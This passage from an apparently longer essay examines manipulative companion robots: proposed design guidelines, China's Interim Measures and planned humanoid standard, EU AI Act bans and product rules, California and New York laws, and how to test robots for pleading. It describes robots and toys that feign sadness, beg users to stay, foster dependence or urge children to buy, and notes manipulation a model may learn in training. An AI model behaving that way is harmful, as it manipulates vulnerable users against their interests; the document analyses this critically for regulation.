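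A workable guideline would therefore treat refusing and urging differently. A robot may refuse to take part in something wrong and truthfully say why. It may also make one truthful request of anyone, as a person may ask a stranger to move aside. It should keep urging someone only if that person, or a young child's parent, has agreed to the purpose beforehand, and it should stop when told to. It should not pretend to suffer in order to get its way.

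Under this guideline, Pepper may question the student about the wallet, and the companion may remind its owner about a charity she chose. The delivery robot may mention the lunch but may not whimper. The robot in the playroom may point out that Sam has had no turn but may not look heartbroken. The man's robot may explain once what his tablets are for, but it may not keep talking about them unless he agreed to that. A hospital could give its medical robot a female voice, but if it hopes the voice will change patients' attitudes, it should explain why it chose that voice.

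A robot should normally stop urging people once they refuse, but emergencies need an exception. A robot leading people out of a burning building should keep urging them to leave even if they want to fetch their coats. It can do so without pretending to be afraid of the fire. The exception should cover only immediate danger to life. Otherwise, a company that wanted its robot to nag could describe almost any missed dose of medication as an emergency.

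## Laws and government rules on manipulative robots

China, the European Union and several American states now have laws that limit how machines may influence people. Ignoring these laws is riskier for a company than ignoring a design guideline, such as one that says robots should stop urging people who have refused. Most of the drafters had chatbots in mind, so whether a law covers a robot often depends on the wording of a definition.

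### China's rules for human-like services

Five Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated all 32 articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures apply to anyone who uses AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and manner of communicating to offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

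Article 8 bans providers from using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. It also bans providers from catering to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer.

It is unclear whether that damage is a separate requirement. The Chinese wording has only a comma at this point, judging by the paraphrase in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). The English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) has "and", while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or". If "and" is right, a regulator would also have to show that a robot's owner had drifted away from friends or family, whereas with "or", dependence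 alone is enough.

Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. A company can break this rule without harming anyone, but a regulator would need evidence of the company's goals, such as internal plans or the formula that its software maximises.

The rule on leaving is the easiest to apply. Under Article 19, a user may ask to leave by using an on-screen control, speaking or entering a keyword. The provider must then stop promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. A robot that answers a child's "Can I go now?" with a frightened face and another question would probably break this rule, regardless of its effect on the child. The December 2025 draft limited this duty to "emotional companionship services" without defining them (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About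 AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*). The final text applies it to every provider that the Measures cover.

Providers must also tell users that they are dealing with AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them to watch their time. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must prominently remind them that AI generates the conversation. The time reminder can be spoken, so a plush toy without a screen could give it. But continuous use is harder to define for a robot that sits in the living room all day, listening and occasionally speaking, than for an app that somebody opens and closes.

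Minors have the most protection. Nobody may offer them a virtual partner, a virtual relative or a similar intimate relationship, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Providers must offer a minors' mode with time limits and reminders of reality. The mode must also let guardians receive safety warnings, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. A toy that calls itself a girl's little sister would break the ban on virtual relatives. A toy that calls itself her "best friend" is a less clear case, because the article doesn't mention friends.

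For older users, the final text requires guidance, clear warnings and prompt help. The draft went further and banned AI systems from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The draft also required a human to take over a conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The final text instead requires the provider to intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, which avoids having a stranger suddenly join what the user thought was a private conversation.

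A provider must assess safety when it launches a service or adds human-like functions, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The Fuzozo plush toy would reach the monthly threshold if a third of the 300,000 toys sold were each used by one person in a given month. The assessment includes length of use, users' ages, protection for children and old people, and complaints. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a company that has not done the assessment properly.

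If no other law sets a penalty, regulators first warn or publicly criticize the company and order it to correct the problem. A company that refuses, or whose case is serious, may have to stop the service and pay a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation has harmed someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. The largest fine is about a fifth of the price of the most expensive U1 humanoid, and most companies would lose far more money from an order to stop the service.

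### Whether the Measures cover robots

The Measures do not mention robots. The draft's definition covered "products or services" (quoted in 贾 and 龙, 2026, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*), but the final definition covers only services. A robot manufacturer could therefore argue that it sells a product and that the Measures do not apply.

The argument is weak for a robot such as Moxie, whose conversations depended on the company's servers, because its maker supplied a service every day. It is stronger for a robot that runs entirely on its own hardware. This creates an awkward incentive, because a companion that works offline protects its owner if the manufacturer closes but might also fall outside the Measures.

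Specialists mostly seem to assume that robots with a conversational service are covered. 段 and colleagues' typical example of emotional AI with a body is children's companion toys, and they advise companies that one product can come under several sets of rules. *AI toys are teaching Chinese Gen Alpha friendship*, in the trade publication Jing Daily, treats the Measures as limits on companion robots. Even before the draft, the Chinese research institute 赛迪研究院 had grouped plush toys and companion humanoids with chatbot apps as one class of product in *人工智能终端落地加速，情感陪伴产品点亮新赛道* (2025).

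In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) would rewrite the definition to cover "products or services" and to list AI pets, which would settle most of the doubt. They also criticise the Measures for leaving "provider" undefined. One company may make a robot's body and another its language model. 董 and 汪 would give the main duties to the company that deals with users, and hold the model's supplier responsible if it knows about a harmful use and does nothing. This is sensible, because the supplier may never see the robot look frightened as it speaks the model's words.

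"Emotional interaction" is vague too. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, has proposed a test with three criteria, according to Singer and Sheehan:

1. The system has an active ability to recognise emotions.
2. What it recognises affects what it produces.
3. It responds in a structured, empathetic style.

A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met any two of Hong's criteria. The U1, with its mood-dependent conversation, would qualify. But Hong's test measures how a machine responds to the user's emotions, whereas much of a robot's influence comes from the emotions it simulates. A toy that cannot detect feelings could tell its owner every evening that it will be lonely without them and still meet at most one criterion.

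### China's guidelines and planned standard for robots

Two more recent Chinese texts explicitly cover robots, but neither has the force of the Interim Measures. On 30 November 2026 the science ministry published ethical guidelines for research on intelligent robots. El Comercio's *China lanzará ley para limitar el “acompañamiento emocional excesivo” de robots humanoides* describes them as recommendations.

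According to Global Times, developers of robots for long-term companionship should assess the risks of attachment, dependence and difficulty leaving, and give users a way to end a conversation and the relationship. Robots for children, old people and people with disabilities need a separate risk assessment and protective features. Longer use and stronger attachment must not be optimisation goals. A reviewer could check that last rule by reading the software's scoring formula, without having to find anyone who had been harmed.

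IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* adds that developers should repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update or a change of use. This is good advice for a robot with a language model, because a new model can change how the robot says goodbye even if its hardware stays the same.

On 2 December the industry ministry published a plan to write a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. According to 周 and 张 in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, the standard would require manufacturers to limit "excessive" emotional companionship and forbid them to induce users to become dependent. Robots would need a one-press switch for emotional behaviour and consent for intimate touch, and would have to keep identifying themselves as robots while switched on.

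unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) points out that the ministry is consulting on whether to start the project, and that no final standard exists. The public can comment until 9 December. El Comercio reports that the drafters would then have 18 months, which would mean a finished text around the middle of 2028. Some headlines have run ahead of this. El Comercio's own calls the plan a law, and Geekweek's *Chiny zakazują miłości do robotów. Koniec wirtualnych romansów z maszynami* (2026) announces that China is banning love for robots.

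The details are also less settled than some reports suggest. The Xinhua report by 周 and 张 describes a robot that identifies itself continuously, while Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) describes a notice at start-up followed by periodic reminders. Users would have quite different experiences under the two versions.

The ministry argues that a new standard is needed because existing ones do not cover high-risk situations or simulated emotion, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı*. It also wants basic safety and companionship functions to remain available without a paywall, particularly for old people. That would limit a company's ability to charge lonely customers for conversation, but the standard would have to restrict companionship while also protecting access to it.

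UBTech, which sells the U1, is among the companies helping to write the standard, along with Unitree and AgiBot. These companies know what engineers can build and test, but they also have an obvious interest in defining "excessive" in a way that restricts their products less.

The three texts cover different robots. The entries below are inferences from their definitions.

| Robot | Interim Measures | Science ministry guidelines | Planned humanoid standard |
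|---|---|---|---|
| U1, a humanoid companion | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Fuzozo, a talking plush toy | Probably | Doubtful, because it does not plan and carry out physical tasks | No |
| Paro, a robot seal that does not speak | Probably not, because it imitates an animal | Doubtful, for the same reason as Fuzozo | No |
| A humanoid shop assistant | Not if it only serves customers | Yes | Yes |

The planned standard would leave out most of the companion robots that people in China now buy, because these are small, soft and not shaped like people.

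### The European Union's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems whether or not they have bodies. Article 5 bans two kinds of manipulation, and both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. To establish a breach of the first, an authority has to show four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
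2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban concerns systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, but the ban does not require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. 董 and 汪 prefer this broader view of vulnerability over the Chinese Measures' reliance on age. It still has gaps. Grief is not on the list, so a man of 40 who has just lost his wife may not qualify and would then have to rely on the first ban, while a widow of 85 may qualify because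 of her age.

The Act takes a middle position in the dispute over whether deception needs a deceiver. The first ban requires a purposeful technique, but the distortion may be either an aim or an effect, and the preamble says that nobody has to intend the harm. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published guidelines that extend the first ban to manipulative techniques a system learns in training, even if nobody wanted it to learn them. A company therefore could not excuse its robot's pleading merely by showing that no employee wrote the words. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts have the final authority to interpret the Act.

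Significant harm is the hardest element to establish for a companion robot. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time. The guidelines give the example of an AI toy that sets children increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture or handling sharp objects, and rewards them with praise and digital prizes. A child could break an arm, which is clearly significant harm. A toy that looks sad at bedtime exploits the child's age in much the same way, but losing half an hour of sleep is not obviously significant harm.

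The Act's preamble allows lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, if the patient or a legal representative has explicitly consented. A robot could therefore urge a stroke patient to complete an agreed set of exercises. Ordinary advertising that complies with other laws does not in itself count as harmful manipulation. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is far higher than the Chinese fines.

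EU consumer law is more useful against the toy that says it is hungry until a family pays. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it, and an authority does not have to show that anyone was harmed. The remaining question would be whether "I'm hungry" is a direct appeal to buy a digital meal, and a company with good legal advice might word the toy's lines to avoid making one.

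### Disclosure and product safety in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Providers of systems intended for children or people with disabilities should take those users' characteristics into account. A company that makes plastic robots for healthy adults might rely on the exception, but it would be unwise to rely on it for a furry robot animal used in a dementia ward.

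段 and colleagues regard disclosure as common ground between China, the EU and the United States, and expect it to make emotional dependence significantly less likely. The experiments with Dutch children give only mixed support for that expectation. Article 50 requires a company to disclose that its toy is artificial, but not that the toy's sadness is fake or that the toy is meant to sell something.

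A robot such as the U1 that infers emotions from a person's face or voice also faces stricter rules, because the Act classes most emotion recognition as high-risk and bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not delay the two bans on manipulation or the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. 段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk as well.

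The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers the robot as a physical machine. Manufacturers must take account of the psychological stress that interaction with a machine may cause. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must respond to people appropriately, in words and through gestures, facial expressions or movement, and communicate what they are about to do. Because these are safety requirements, they are better suited to preventing a robot from frightening a patient by reaching over her than to preventing it from using charm to sell her a subscription. The regulation also excludes many household appliances covered by other electrical rules, which may include small home companion robots.

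The new Toy Safety Regulation covers products intended for play by children under 14. Safety under the regulation includes mental health, so the manufacturer of a digital toy must consider psychological risks before selling it. The regulation could therefore apply to a toy that acts clingy, even without proof that the toy had already harmed a child. But its requirements apply only from 1 August 2030.

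### American laws

American law relies more on disclosure and lawsuits. California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. Its definition, which does not require a screen, covers AI systems that converse in natural language, respond in a human-like way, and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions.

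According to 董 and 汪's summary, the California law excludes systems limited to particular functions, certain characters in games, and voice assistants in consumer devices that neither maintain a relationship nor provoke emotional responses. The exclusion for voice assistants implies that the law can apply to physical devices. A robot that remembers its owner and says it missed her would have trouble qualifying for this exclusion. Paro would fall outside the law because it does not converse.

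California requires an operator to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. But the law does not forbid companies to encourage attachment, and a robot may beg a child to stay once it has disclosed that it is AI. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

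In January 2026, Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, proposed a four-year halt to sales of toys with companion chatbots.

According to 董 and 汪, New York's law defines an AI companion as a system that remembers the user to personalise its responses, takes the initiative in emotional exchanges, and keeps up a continuing conversation. A robot that recalls a bad day at school and asks about it the next morning fits this definition well, but one that never raises a subject itself might not, even if its owner becomes attached to it. The operator must tell users at the beginning and at least every three hours that the companion is not human, and must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general enforces these duties and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

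No federal law specifically covers companion robots. Singer and Sheehan mention an inquiry that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened in September 2025 into how leading chatbots affect children, and a bipartisan bill from Senator Josh Hawley to protect children from "predatory" chatbots. The FTC can also use its general power against deceptive and unfair business practices. It would have a fairly simple case against a company that falsely told parents its robot stopped when asked.

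Courts may matter as much as legislatures. 段 and colleagues describe a federal case in Florida over the chatbot Character.AI, in which the judge allowed claims about the app's design to proceed under product liability law, which covers defective products. A robot's maker would find it even harder than a chatbot's maker to deny that it sells a product. The judge also did not accept, at that stage, that everything a language model produces is automatically protected speech. The parties later settled, so there was no final ruling.

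辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China recognises that users are vulnerable and builds social values into its rules. This is partly right, but California's special rules for minors and New York's repeated reminders are also based on the idea that some users need help long before a crisis.

### Comparing the legal thresholds

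Suppose a toy robot trembles and asks a six-year-old girl to stay whenever she says goodbye, and she usually plays for another ten minutes. If the Chinese Measures cover the toy, the request to stay probably breaks the rule on leaving. The same robot may be lawful in California if the company makes the required disclosures.

In the EU, the girl's age would count as a vulnerability, and an experiment could show that the pleading changes her behaviour. Ten minutes of play would not be significant harm. If the toy kept her awake every night for months and her doctor found that her health had suffered, an authority would have a much stronger case.

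| Rule | What it targets | Must harm be shown? | Who must prove it? | How could someone test a robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, exit rule | Obstructing a user who wants to leave | No | The regulator, with the company's own assessment as evidence | Say goodbye repeatedly and record the responses |
| China, ban on inducing dependence | Excessive catering that makes users dependent | Unclear | The regulator, with the same assessment | Follow owners' use and relationships over months |
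| EU, bans on manipulation | Manipulative techniques; exploiting vulnerability | Yes, significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it | The authority, for every element | Compare versions with and without the feature, then look for harm |
| EU, disclosure | Failing to make clear that users face AI | No | The authority | Ask users what they think they are dealing with |
| California | Missing notices and crisis procedures | An injury, if a user sues | The user who sues | Check notices, timers and replies to users in distress |
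| New York | Missing notices and crisis procedures | No | The attorney general | The same checks |
| US, FTC's general powers | Deceptive or unfair practices | For unfairness, substantial injury or its likelihood; for deception, no | The FTC | Compare the advertising with the robot's behaviour |

The burden of proof can matter more than the wording of a ban. A parent in California cannot see how a robot's software chooses what to say when a conversation ends, and may have to sue before the company hands over any documents. Chinese providers must produce a safety assessment even if no one has complained, although they write it themselves.

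From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new rules on defective products that cover software and medically recognised psychological damage. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. A family making a claim over a child's robot would still need to show that the child was injured, and sadness at losing the robot would not normally be enough.

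Nobody yet knows which approach protects users best. Before the Chinese Measures took effect, Singer and Sheehan wrote that neither the Chinese nor the Californian model had been tested at scale. Early signs suggest that the Chinese rules change products. Eastern Eye reports that companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed intimate role-play from some chatbots after July, but this does not show that users have become less dependent.

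### What counts as excessive companionship

Infobae's *Nuevo manual para robots para evitar que los humanos se “enamoren”* (2026) objects that the drafters of China's planned standard have yet to decide what "excessive" companionship is, how to establish that a robot does not foster dependence, and how to verify compliance. The objection also applies to the Interim Measures, which ban excessive catering without defining it.

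China's industry ministry fears that distorted bonds with robots threaten people's dignity and their physical and mental health, as quoted by Geekweek. The ministry thus gives a reason for a limit but does not say where the limit is. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Economic Information Daily in July that the Interim Measures still needed supporting standards. China's rules on generative AI also began with broad demands, and a technical committee later specified how companies should test training data and output.

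A limit on hours would be easy to check but often unfair. A housebound man may talk to a robot for six hours a day and still phone his sister every evening, while someone else may give up a friendship after a month of short conversations. Measuring dependence directly would be more accurate, but the company would have to monitor its customers' moods and relationships, and the same data would help it manipulate them. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan raises the related problem that providers have to pay attention to users' condition to protect them, but nobody has defined how far they may intervene. She also wants regulators to turn principles into design requirements that auditors can check.

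A standard could regulate what a robot does, not how its owner feels about it. It could forbid a robot to ask someone to stay after they say goodbye, claim that it suffers when left alone, discourage its owner from seeing other people, or offer to feel better in return for payment. A robot could meet this standard and still have a devoted owner, which seems right, since people also become devoted to cars and teddy bears.

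The drafters would still have to choose a pass mark, because no test can guarantee that a language model will never plead. If a robot pleads in a fraction *p* of goodbyes, the chance that it gets through *n* independent goodbyes without pleading is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even a robot that pleads 3% of the time would get through a hundred goodbyes without pleading in about one test out of twenty. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, a laboratory would need about 3,000 goodbyes without pleading. Software can run that many conversations overnight, but a person also has to check the robot's facial expressions.
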